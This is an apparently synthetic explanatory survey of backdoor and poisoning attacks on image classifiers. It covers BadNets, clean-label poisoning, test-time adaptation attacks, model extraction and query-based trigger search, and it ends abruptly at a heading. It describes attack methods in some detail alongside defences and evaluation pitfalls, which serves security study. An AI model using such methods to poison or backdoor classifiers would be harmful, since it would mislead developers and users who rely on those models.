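# Black-box backdoor attacks on image classifiers and whether their triggers survive filtering and detection

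## Backdoors, triggers and how an attack is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that an image classifier learns in training. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture, and behaves normally otherwise. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a few bright pixels in one corner, or a faint change across the whole picture that a person would not notice. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

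Many published attacks assume that the attacker has considerable control over how the victim trains the model. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most add altered pictures to the training data or send pictures to the finished model, which are very different kinds of access. Researchers use a handful of easily misread measurements to determine whether a backdoor is feasible under these limits and whether its trigger still works after blurring, compression or screening.

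### What training does, and how a backdoor gets in

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes the pixels of a picture as numbers and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the answer. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the picture to pick out edges and patches of colour and combine these into larger shapes.

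Training sets the model's parameters. The developer feeds in labelled pictures, and a loss function measures how far the model's probabilities are from each label. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The algorithm doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so it adjusts the parameters to fit a frog labelled "horse" just as it would for a real horse.

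In the standard attack, the attacker picks some training pictures, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target class and returns them to the training set. The pictures may show frogs, trucks and ships. The trigger is the one thing they share, so the easiest way to fit them is to tie the trigger to the target class. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, give an objective that covers most attacks of this kind. In slightly simpler notation, training looks for the parameters that make this total as small as possible:

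$$\text{total loss} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, C} \ell\big(y,\, f_\theta(x)\big)}_{\text{clean pictures}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{x'\,\in\, P} \ell\big(y_t,\, f_\theta(x')\big)}_{\text{poisoned pictures}}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $\theta$ its parameters. $C$ holds the clean pictures $x$ with their true labels $y$, and $P$ holds the poisoned pictures $x'$, which carry the trigger and the target label $y_t$. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the given label. The sum over clean pictures is ordinary training and keeps the model accurate. The sum over poisoned pictures creates the backdoor. Fitting one set barely interferes with fitting the other, because clean pictures do not contain the trigger and a large network has enough capacity to fit both.

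The victim minimises the loss by training the model. An attacker who can only poison data chooses only $P$ and its label $y_t$ in the formula. *NT-ML* (2025) notes that the loss has the same form as in the training of a benign model. The training code therefore contains no unusual line for the victim to find.

Qiao and colleagues describe adding a pixel trigger as $x' = x\cdot(1-m) + t\cdot m$, where $t$ is the pattern and the mask $m$ sets how strongly it covers each pixel. The pattern replaces the pixel when $m$ is 1 and blends in faintly when $m$ is small. Other triggers change the strength of a few of the frequencies that make up an image and leave no patch.

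### BadNets

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, identifies BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, checks its accuracy on a private set of test images, and accepts it if the score is good enough.

Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the false label. In a harder version, the trigger was meant to make the network label every digit as the next one up, and this worked more than 99% of the time. Some filters in the network's first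 layer responded specifically to the trigger.

In the road-sign experiment that made the attack famous, the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with these stickers as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, close to the 90.0% of a network without a backdoor. However, the network backdoored with the bomb trigger was only 76.3% accurate on clean speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%, and a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

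The attacker ran the training and, in some of the MNIST runs, adjusted its settings so that the model would learn from the poisoned data. The backdoor itself, however, came from altered pictures and labels. Gu and colleagues reported that poisoning 10% of the training set was enough. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the attack on small colour photographs and found that about 75 of the 50,000 pictures, or 0.15%, were enough.

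### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and poison rate

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. An attacker wants high clean accuracy and a high ASR with a low poison rate.

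Many of the results in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 1,000 test images in each class. Qiao and colleagues use a poison rate of 5%, so the attacker alters 2,500 training images. If the target class is "horse" and the attacker picks the images at random, about 250 of them will already be horses, and the other 2,250 or so will be falsely labeled as horses.

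After training, the evaluator adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images that do not show horses. An ASR of 99% means that the model labels 8,910 of them "horse". A model that guessed at random among ten classes would label about 900 of them "horse", for an ASR of about 10%.

The 10% figure is less reliable than it looks because a good model does not guess at random. Qiao and colleagues' unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.14%. If its mistakes fell evenly across the wrong classes, and the trigger had no effect on it, it would classify only about 70 of the 9,000 images as horses, an ASR below 1%. Papers differ on which test images they count. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, and so does *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer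 Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), includes all test images. With the real horses included, the same unpoisoned model scores about 10% simply by recognising horses.

Whether the attack success rate (ASR) counts images from the target class hardly matters when the ASR is 99%, but it matters a good deal when a defence has lowered it to, say, 8%. If those images are counted, an ASR of 8% means the trigger no longer works. If they are excluded, the trigger may still be causing about ten times as many errors as an accurate model would make anyway, unless the defence itself has made the model less accurate.

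On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, Qiao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 92.05% and an ASR of 98.24% for BadNets, and 92.91% and 99.88% for their own attack. On 10,000 test images, the BadNets model made about 109 more mistakes than the unpoisoned model, and the model poisoned with the newer attack made about 23 more. A developer can see this loss only by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on clean data, which somebody who unknowingly trained on poisoned data does not have.

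Cruder kinds of poisoning, such as label flipping, are easier to notice. In label flipping, the attacker falsifies labels without adding a trigger, aiming to make the model worse in general. NIST points out that a large drop in the usual performance scores tends to reveal such attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping with backdoor poisoning on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Backdoor poisoning reached an ASR between 96.7% and 100% in every condition, while clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The models included random forests and linear classifiers, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

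Papers also calculate poison rates from different totals, so the rates need care when compared. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the training set and kept the originals, so 2,500 copies added to 50,000 images make up 4.8% of the enlarged set. Turner and colleagues often give the share of a single class, so their "6%" is 300 images, or 0.6% of all the training data.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

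The attacks described so far are dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned images carry labels that do not match what they show. These attacks are vulnerable because a person can see the mismatch. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, many of them plainly mislabelled, and finding just one such image could be enough to reveal the attack.

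In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps a label that looks right. This suits an attacker who can submit pictures but can't control their labels, which is why NIST calls it the more realistic setting. The attack is also harder to carry out. The obvious method, stamping the trigger on real pictures of horses and keeping the label "horse", mostly fails. Turner and colleagues stamped 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, and got the ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model can fit the label from the horse's shape alone, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

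Their remedy was to distort each image slightly before stamping it with the trigger, so that a person would still accept the label but a model would struggle to classify the image without the trigger. With 75 such images, the ASR passed 50% for half of the classes. When they stamped every image in the target class, the model came to depend on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class without it.

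Developers commonly flip and crop training pictures at random to give the model more variety. In the same experiments, this made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Placing a copy of the trigger in all four corners solved the problem, and random flips and crops then raised the ASR. An attacker who does not know the victim's training process has to design for such steps in advance.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

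Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described four years before BadNets. An adversarial example is a picture with a small change, often too small to see, designed to make a model misclassify that particular picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration of two panda pictures that look identical to a person, only one of which the network classifies correctly.

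The model in this case is honestly trained. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for the change:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ of the training loss $J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in its direction. Each change is tiny, but the effects add up over the thousands of pixels in a picture. The changes depend on the picture $x$, so the attacker must recalculate them for each new picture.

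A backdoor attacker interferes before or during training and can choose any trigger. The attacker needs no calculation afterwards, because the same sticker works on any stop sign. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models" and expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed. They reason that neural networks are meant to recognize features of a picture and treat them specially.

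An experiment can tell the two apart by showing the trigger to an unpoisoned model. Gu and colleagues did this with the yellow square, in a version of the attack that sent each stickered sign to a random wrong class. The unpoisoned network's average accuracy was 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on stickered ones, so the sticker alone lowered accuracy slightly. The backdoored network's accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%. Without this control, a high ASR does not prove that a backdoor exists, because a single pattern can mislead even an unpoisoned model on many different images.

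### Where a defender can act

A defender can intervene in the training data, in the model, or at the incoming image. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests 20 attacks against 32 defences, sorts defences into finer stages, which map fairly easily onto these three points. It classifies 18 of the 32 defences as working on a model after training, and only six as working on incoming images.

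Defenses applied to the training data either look for poisoned images and remove them, or train the model in a way that keeps those images from implanting a backdoor. These defenses require access to the data and, according to NIST, work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of it. An attacker who poisons a smaller share to avoid detection risks a weaker backdoor.

Many organisations download a finished model and never see its training data. A US intelligence research programme on backdoors therefore concentrated on the model itself, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. A defender can examine the parameters for anomalies, or work backwards to find a pattern that would act as a trigger, and then try to repair the model. The programme's final report lists removing a backdoor completely without harming normal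 performance as an unsolved problem.

The defender's last opportunity comes when an image arrives for classification. The defender can filter every image, for instance by blurring or compressing it, to try to destroy any trigger without having to know whether one is present. The drop in clean accuracy measures the harm done by filtering. The defender can also try to detect triggered images and reject them. A detector is judged by its true positive rate, which is the share of triggered images it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of clean images it flags by mistake.

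Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Even when both rates are good, most alarms can be false if triggers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures carry a trigger, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the triggered pictures and 495 clean ones, so more than four in five of its alarms are false.

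## Whether queries alone can implant a backdoor

Papers on backdoors use "black-box" both for attackers who poison training data without knowing the model and for attackers who query a finished model. Poisoned data can implant a backdoor. Queries can do so only if the operator later trains the model on the images people submit.

### Kinds of access

| Access | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can see |
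| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of training | The data, the labels, the training settings and the parameters | Everything |
| Black-box poisoning | A small share of the training pictures, sometimes with their labels | Nothing about the victim's model or training process |
| Query-only access with scores | Only the attacker's own inputs to the finished model | The probability the model gives to each class |
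| Query-only access with labels | Only the attacker's own inputs to the finished model | The winning class |

Scores give an attacker much more information than labels. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a picture of a frog as "horse", and overlaying a pattern raises the model's probability for "horse" from 2% to 6%. An attacker who sees scores knows that the pattern is helping, while one who sees only labels gets "frog" both times and learns almost nothing.

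Knowing a model is also different from being able to change it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the parameters, and "grey-box" usually means that the attacker knows some of the relevant details. Someone who has downloaded a public model knows every parameter of the copy a company runs on its own servers, but can't change any of them there.

### What LFBA and LADDER assume

Two of the best-known attacks described as black-box come from overlapping teams at Delft University of Technology: LFBA, a low-frequency attack by Qiao and colleagues, and a successor that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) presented in *LADDER*. In both, the attacker is a malicious data provider who adds poisoned images to a public training set but does not control the victim's training and knows nothing about the victim's model.

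In the attack Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker designs a trigger, poisons a dataset with it and releases the dataset. A user then downloads the data and trains a model on it, out of the attacker's sight. Liu and colleagues have in mind companies that collect data online to train a private model so that outsiders cannot access it, which leaves the attacker with no model to query.

The attacker still has to choose a good trigger, because a model may fail to learn one that is too faint. Both attacks test candidates on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. In LFBA, the attacker poisons some pictures with a candidate trigger, continues training a partly trained surrogate on them, and measures how well it has learned the backdoor. LADDER works in much the same way, but its surrogate has already learned from clean data, and the attacker resets it after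 each test. Neither procedure uses the victim's model, so the attacker sends it no queries.

This leaves the attacker without feedback. If the victim's network differs from the surrogate, a trigger that worked on the surrogate might fail, and the attacker would not find out until someone used the trigger. Liu and colleagues therefore tested various combinations of surrogate and victim architectures, and report that triggers performed very consistently across them. The black-box claim depends heavily on that result, since this attacker has no other way to adjust to an unknown model.

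Their comparison of earlier work also lists BadNets as a black-box attack, although the attacker in the original BadNets paper trained the model. The label makes sense if it covers any attack that needs only altered images and labels, regardless of what the original attacker could do. It does not imply that the attacker queried a model.

### The argument against implanting by query

The case that query-only access cannot implant a backdoor has two premises:

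1. To implant a backdoor is to change a model so that a trigger has an effect it did not have before.
2. A query to a fixed model does not change the model.

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before the attacker's first query and $\theta_n$ the parameters after $n$ queries. If the model is fixed, $\theta_n = \theta_0$, and for any picture $x$ and any trigger $T$

$$f_{\theta_n}(T(x)) \;=\; f_{\theta_0}(T(x)).$$

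Queries alone cannot implant a backdoor in a model whose weights stay fixed, because they do not change how it responds to any input. An attacker may use them to discover a pattern that steers the model, but this is a found trigger, which would have worked before the first query. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) call their query-only technique a backdoor attack, but they state explicitly that it activates behaviour already present in the model and installs nothing.

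The first premise holds if "change a model" covers more than the parameters. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a network's architecture or in the surrounding code. Both require write access to the system, which queries to a fixed model do not provide. The safest reading is that a backdoor must be stored in something the system keeps from one image to the next.

Some researchers use the word "backdoor" more loosely. Abbasi and colleagues include "on-the-fly" attacks in their survey of backdoors. These attacks add the trigger or some other necessary change only at test time. Some of them combine a specially calculated change to the input with a model the attacker has already poisoned. Others, such as AnyDoor, apply a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many pictures, to a model that nobody has tampered with.

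Calling the second kind a backdoor can mislead a defender. Searching the training data for poison, or comparing the parameters with those of a trusted copy, will reveal nothing wrong, because the attack changes neither the data nor the parameters.

The second premise holds for any classifier whose operator freezes it after training, but not if the operator lets users' pictures change the model. For example, a company might save submitted pictures and add them to its next training set. The attacker would then be supplying training data, and the attack would be ordinary black-box poisoning, probably with labels someone else chose. A model that changes while it is answering queries is a harder case.

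### Models that learn from their inputs

A classifier trained on clear photographs often does badly in fog or poor light. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to such conditions during use, based only on the incoming unlabelled pictures. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures with severely distorted contrast. Its accuracy rose from 19.2% to 84.3% after a method called TENT had adapted it to 40 batches of similar pictures.

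Many of these methods work through batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales the values passing through a network:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $h_i$ is a value that the layer receives for picture $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of such values, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A fixed model uses a mean and variance from training. Test-time adaptation commonly recalculates them from the current batch, so the answer for one person's picture depends on what other people have submitted.

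If a batch contains 19 ordinary pictures, whose values at some point in the network average 1, and one picture from the attacker, whose value is 21, the batch mean is 2. An ordinary picture with a value of 2, which would be above the average without the attacker's picture, is now rescaled to zero. The later layers therefore receive a different signal for that picture, even though nobody has altered it.

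TENT also adjusts the layer's scale and shift parameters to make the model more confident in its predictions, and keeps the adjusted values for the next batch. An attacker who distorts the mean affects only the current batch, but a parameter update lasts until something reverses it, so only the update could amount to a backdoor.

#### Attacks without a trigger

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious pictures could make a model misclassify somebody else's unaltered picture in the same batch. When 5% of the batch was malicious, the model gave the unaltered picture the attacker's chosen label more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and snow.

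However, Wu and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of access, including the model's current parameters and a view of the other images in the batch. The attack also has no trigger, since the attacker calculates the malicious images for one target in one batch. In most of the experiments, Wu and colleagues ignored the parameter update when designing those images and relied only on the batch mean and variance, so the attack seems unlikely to have much lasting effect.

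The attacker in the work of Cong and colleagues has far less access, and does not even need to see the model's answers. The attacker knows which adaptation method is in use and can train a surrogate on similar data. Against one method, DUA, even the surrogate is unnecessary. DUA keeps running averages of the mean and variance, and pictures with random noise added are enough to throw them off. Ten such pictures cut a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

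These attacks aim only to make the model worse, and the damage wears off. Cong and colleagues fed a DUA model 500 poisoned pictures and then 500 ordinary ones, and measured 66.2% accuracy on blurred pictures. With 50 poisoned pictures, accuracy was 66.6%. When the poisoned pictures came last, it was 44.4%. Cong and colleagues accept that recovery is inevitable with their attacks and leave irreversible damage to future work. The damage is not easy to prevent by filtering, since compressing the poisoned pictures as JPEGs did not stop the attack on TTT, another adaptation method.

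Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, found a way to do longer-lasting damage with only queries and responses. The attacker submits labelled pictures of one class, say cats, and keeps any that the model gets wrong to submit again later. The model has no true labels, so it trains on its own wrong answers as if they were correct. Many adaptation methods also train on randomly altered versions of each picture, which spreads the mistake to similar pictures. The boundary of the neighbouring class shifts to include more cats, which gives the attacker more misclassified pictures to resubmit, and eventually the model stops answering "cat".

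In a toy simulation with two classes, Hoang and colleagues got this collapse only when the attacker reused mistakes and the model trained on altered copies. Without the altered copies, the boundary moved but the model did not collapse completely. Slower updates also helped limit the collapse. They write that once a model has collapsed, the only remedy is to reset its parameters to their original values.

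This is a counterexample to the second premise. Someone with only query access changes the model's parameters, and the change persists after the queries stop. It still isn't a backdoor, because the model fails on ordinary pictures of cats and the attacker has no pattern that switches the failure on or off.

#### An attack with a trigger

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) comes much closer to a backdoor. It considers a shared service that adapts to batches of pictures from many users. The attacker wants every picture with a certain trigger to receive a chosen label, and everything else to look normal. The trigger can be a patch on an object that another user photographs, so the attacker does not need to tamper with other users' submissions.

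The attacker knows the parameters of the model as the operator first deployed it, perhaps because it is a public download, but not the adaptation method, the later parameters or anyone else's pictures. The attacker repeatedly divides a private collection of pictures into three groups. Some get the trigger and stand in for the victims' pictures, some stay untouched and stand in for other users' pictures, and the rest get small adjustable changes. The attacker runs each mixture through the original model and tunes the changes so that predictions for the triggered pictures move towards the target label while predictions for the untouched ones stay the same. The attacker then submits pictures with these changes to the real service.

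The two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the tuning steps, with improvements to the attack making the side effects worse. In one comparison, simply adding the two objectives together reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 87% to 38%. Nguyen and Nguyen instead prioritized the attack and took account of side effects only where this did not conflict too strongly with it, which brought the ASR to 91%.

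Across three datasets, two triggers and five adaptation methods, the attack success rate was between 67% and 97%. Without the attacker's pictures, it never exceeded 4%, which shows that the triggers had almost no effect on the model until those pictures implanted the backdoor.

Earlier attacks were much weaker by this standard. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argued that previous work had overstated the danger by giving attackers too much access, and found adaptation methods "more robust than previously believed" under realistic assumptions. Its own attack, which was not designed for triggers, reached an ASR of at most 9% in Nguyen and Nguyen's tests on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and between 23% and 61% after they adapted it to the task. These later results suggest that the adaptation methods seemed robust partly because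 of the choice of attack.

There are good reasons to doubt that the trigger lasts. The attack works when the attacker's images share a batch with the victim's, and it counts as a success when the model gives the wrong label in that batch. The attacker tunes the images using only the original, unadapted parameters, so the tuning favours images that distort the batch mean and variance and does not reward changes that would survive into later batches. TENT calculates a new mean and variance for every batch, so most of the effect should vanish when the attacker stops.

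One result suggests otherwise. Against CoTTA, a method that averages the parameters over time, the ASR fell to about 13%, but it rose to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images. Nguyen and Nguyen think that these variations produce consistent updates, which build up in the average, whereas erratic ones would cancel out. If they are right, part of the attack is stored in the parameters and might outlast the batch. Measuring the ASR some batches after the attacker had stopped would show whether it does.

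The papers on adaptation also disagree about how to classify the attacker's access. Cong and colleagues say their attacker has only query access, but Hoang and colleagues classify the same attack as white-box, and Nguyen and Nguyen classify it as grey-box. Grey-box seems the fairest description, because the attacker never sees the victim's parameters but knows which adaptation method the victim uses.

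The danger depends on the model adapting to different users' inputs together. Wu and colleagues point out that some methods adapt to each picture separately, so one user's input cannot affect another's result, but these methods usually perform worse. They also found that it helped to start from a model trained to resist adversarial examples and to mix the mean and variance from training with those of the batch. An operator can give up some of the benefit of adaptation for safety, or all of it by freezing the model.

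### Copying a model and backdooring the copy

An attacker can also use queries to copy the victim's model and put the backdoor in the copy. This kind of copying is called model extraction. The attacker sends the victim's model many images, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a substitute model to reproduce them. The attacker needs neither the original training data nor any knowledge of the victim's architecture.

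*B3* (2023) adds a backdoor to this method. Its attacker is a malicious model provider who wants a "rare" model, one whose training data is hard to obtain. People who can't train such a model themselves will want to download it or pay to query it. The attacker copies the model using a carefully constructed set of queries, to keep the cost down, and implants a backdoor in the copy. To design the trigger, the attacker finds the neuron with the most influence on the target label and uses it to strengthen the link between the trigger and that label. The attacker then offers the copy to users.

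The experiments covered simulated victims and a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud. The paper reports a high attack success rate with good accuracy on clean images, and that the backdoor withstood two common defences: pruning, which removes neurons, and Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model.

The attack left Alibaba's model unchanged, and its legitimate users could rely on it as before. The owner loses exclusive use of a valuable model, and the people who adopt the copy get the backdoor. The attacker had complete control over the copy's training, which is the strongest form of access, and used the queries to make the copy good enough that people would want it.

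How realistic this is depends largely on the resources extraction requires. Earlier research put the cost of a reasonable copy of one image-analysis service at as little as $30. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) identified parts of the usual procedure that take a lot of computing time and contribute little. Its leaner method produced copies that generalised better, and it used the fewest queries and the least running time of the methods compared. The paper concludes that extraction remains a substantial threat. Even when extraction is easier, the attacker still has to persuade people to use the copy.

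Extraction can also expose the thief to a backdoor. *HoneypotNet* (2025) describes a defence in which the model's owner alters its answers so that any copy trained on them contains a backdoor. The owner does not need to retrain the original or identify the thieves among its customers. Because the thief lets the owner choose the training labels, the thief is as open to poisoning as any developer who uses a stranger's data. The backdoor goes into the copy in both *B3* and *HoneypotNet*, but a different party plants it in each.

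A copy can also help the attacker look for patterns that mislead the victim's model. The attacker can use the copy's gradients to look for these patterns, then try them on the victim's model. Any pattern that works there is a found trigger, because the victim's model has not changed.

### What would count as a query-only backdoor attack

The name should belong to attacks in which queries to a model give that same model a new response to a trigger, and the response remains after the attacker has gone. This is something an evaluator can measure. Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters, and any other state the model retains, after the attacker has stopped and $k$ further batches of ordinary pictures have passed through the model. The quantity of interest is

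$$\Delta_k = \text{ASR}(\theta_k) - \text{ASR}(\theta_0),$$

where both terms use the same trigger and the same test pictures, with none of the attacker's pictures in the batch.

For a fixed model, $\Delta_k$ is always zero. The evaluator would also have to check clean accuracy, because a model that labels every image "horse" would have an ASR of 100% for that class with any trigger or none.

By this standard, LFBA and LADDER are black-box poisoning attacks, and *B3* steals a model and then carries out a backdoor attack with full control of training. Cerreta and Costa's technique uses only queries, but it exploits an existing weakness. Queries alone could implant a backdoor only in an adapting model. Hoang and colleagues showed that queries alone can permanently change such a model, and Nguyen and Nguyen showed that submitted pictures can make it respond to a trigger, at least while they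 are in the same batch as the victim's. An attack that did both would implant a backdoor with queries alone, and the argument about fixed models does not rule this out.

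## Triggers found in a model nobody has tampered with

A model can respond to a trigger that nobody planted. In an example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". The paper also mentions earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made models more likely to answer "deer".

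### How found triggers compare with implanted ones

One definition can cover both kinds. According to Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a model $f_\theta$ is vulnerable if it classifies ordinary pictures well and there is a fixed transformation $T$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell\big(y_t,\, f_\theta(T(x))\big)\,\big] \;\le\; \tau .$$

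Here $x$ ranges over the pictures the attacker wants the model to misclassify, $y_t$ is the target label and $\tau$ is a small threshold. The average loss is this low only if the model reliably gives the target label. A person must still give the altered picture its original label.

The two kinds of trigger differ mainly in who caused the weakness, which this definition deliberately leaves out. Tao and colleagues attribute triggers in untampered models mainly to the make-up of the training data, and partly to the model's architecture and training procedure.

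Triggers found in an untampered model can work on as many pictures as implanted ones. In a standard ImageNet model, Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, that produced the target label on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. The implanted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture. They conclude that the found trigger is easier to exploit, but an attacker who implants a trigger chooses its size, and the BadNets experiments on digits needed only one pixel. That attacker can also choose a trigger that looks innocent, such as a Post-it note, while someone searching an existing model has to use whatever pattern it responds to.

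Tao and colleagues examined 56 models downloaded from the internet, including some for text, and found 315 of these weaknesses, with at least one in every model. Scanners built for implanted backdoors found at most 65. They also guessed that models would have similar weaknesses in the frequencies that make up a picture, and found a trigger there that mainly changed the high frequencies and had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89.4% across 20 models. These experiments all required a copy of each model, so they do not show what someone could find with queries alone.

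Retraining on clean data also affects implanted and found triggers differently. Clean pictures don't link an implanted trigger to its target class, so further training on them can weaken the link. A found trigger relies on what the model learned from clean pictures. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, retrained eight CIFAR-100 models on a tenth of their original training data. The average ASR of a found trigger fell only from about 95% to 86%, although it dropped below 70% on two of the models. Tao and colleagues had more success retraining models on pictures that contained found triggers. This removed the weaknesses they had studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, but the defender has to find the triggers first.

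### Finding a universal pattern with queries

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how to improve a pattern, but one who can only query the model must try a pattern on some sample pictures, check the output, and try another. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, far too many to test one at a time, so the attacker needs a more efficient way to search.

One shortcut is to consider only patterns that a few numbers can describe. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) used Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for drawing natural-looking textures, and controlled it with four settings. The paper searched these settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate how well untested settings would work and how uncertain each estimate is, then tries the settings with the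 largest expected improvement.

The attacker targeted Inception v3, an ImageNet model, and saw only its top label for each picture. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. The model misclassified 71.4% of 5,000 test pictures after the attacker added a pattern found using 50 other pictures as samples. Using 500 samples raised this to 72.9%. The search converged within 100 queries, but each query meant testing a pattern on every sample, so even the smallest search, with 50 samples, could involve submitting 5,000 pictures to the model.

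The model misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered pictures and about 27% of pictures with random noise of the same strength. Most of the remaining increase came from the choice of Perlin noise. The best 2% of patterns with random settings caused errors on at least 70.2% of pictures, so an attacker who tried 100 such patterns could expect about two to do roughly as well as the optimised one.

The Perlin patterns made the model misclassify pictures, but not as a chosen label. For about 80% of the patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on at most 10% of pictures. Most of them would be poor triggers by the usual definition of attack success rate (ASR).

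*Sparse-RS* (2020) searches for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture, that makes the model predict a chosen class. The search changes a small square within the patch and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to predicting that class on 30 sample pictures. The attacker needs the model's scores to measure this. After every 10,000 queries, the search switches to new pictures and positions so that the patch does not become too specialised to the old ones.

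With a budget of 100,000 queries, the patches succeeded 70.8% of the time against a VGG network, averaged over ten target classes. A variant that changed the patch by a different rule reached 72.9%. Patches designed on another network and simply tried on this one succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, so the queries made a large difference. The budget amounts to 100,000 pictures if each picture counts as a query, or 3 million if testing a patch on all 30 samples counts as one.

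Lack of access to the parameters still made the attack less successful. In a separate test with patches tailored to individual pictures, the same kind of search succeeded on 72.7% of pictures within 50,000 queries, compared with 99.4% for an attack that could calculate gradients.

### BADAAS

Cerreta and Costa use queries to make a classifier perform a second task that its owner never intended. Their tool, BADAAS ("Backdoor-as-a-Service"), searches for a mask, which is a fixed set of changes to different regions of an image. A wrapper program applies the mask to the attacker's images, submits them to the classifier and translates its outputs. For example, the wrapper might report the letter A whenever a digit classifier outputs "4".

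BADAAS represents each mask as a tree. Each branching point divides a region in two, and each end point specifies a change, such as darkening its region. The search starts with 32 random trees. In each generation it scores them all, keeps the best four, and creates the rest by combining good trees and altering them at random. A mask scores well if the victim's model gives a high probability to the intended label for each group of pictures, but a deep tree lowers the score slightly.

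#### Digits and faces

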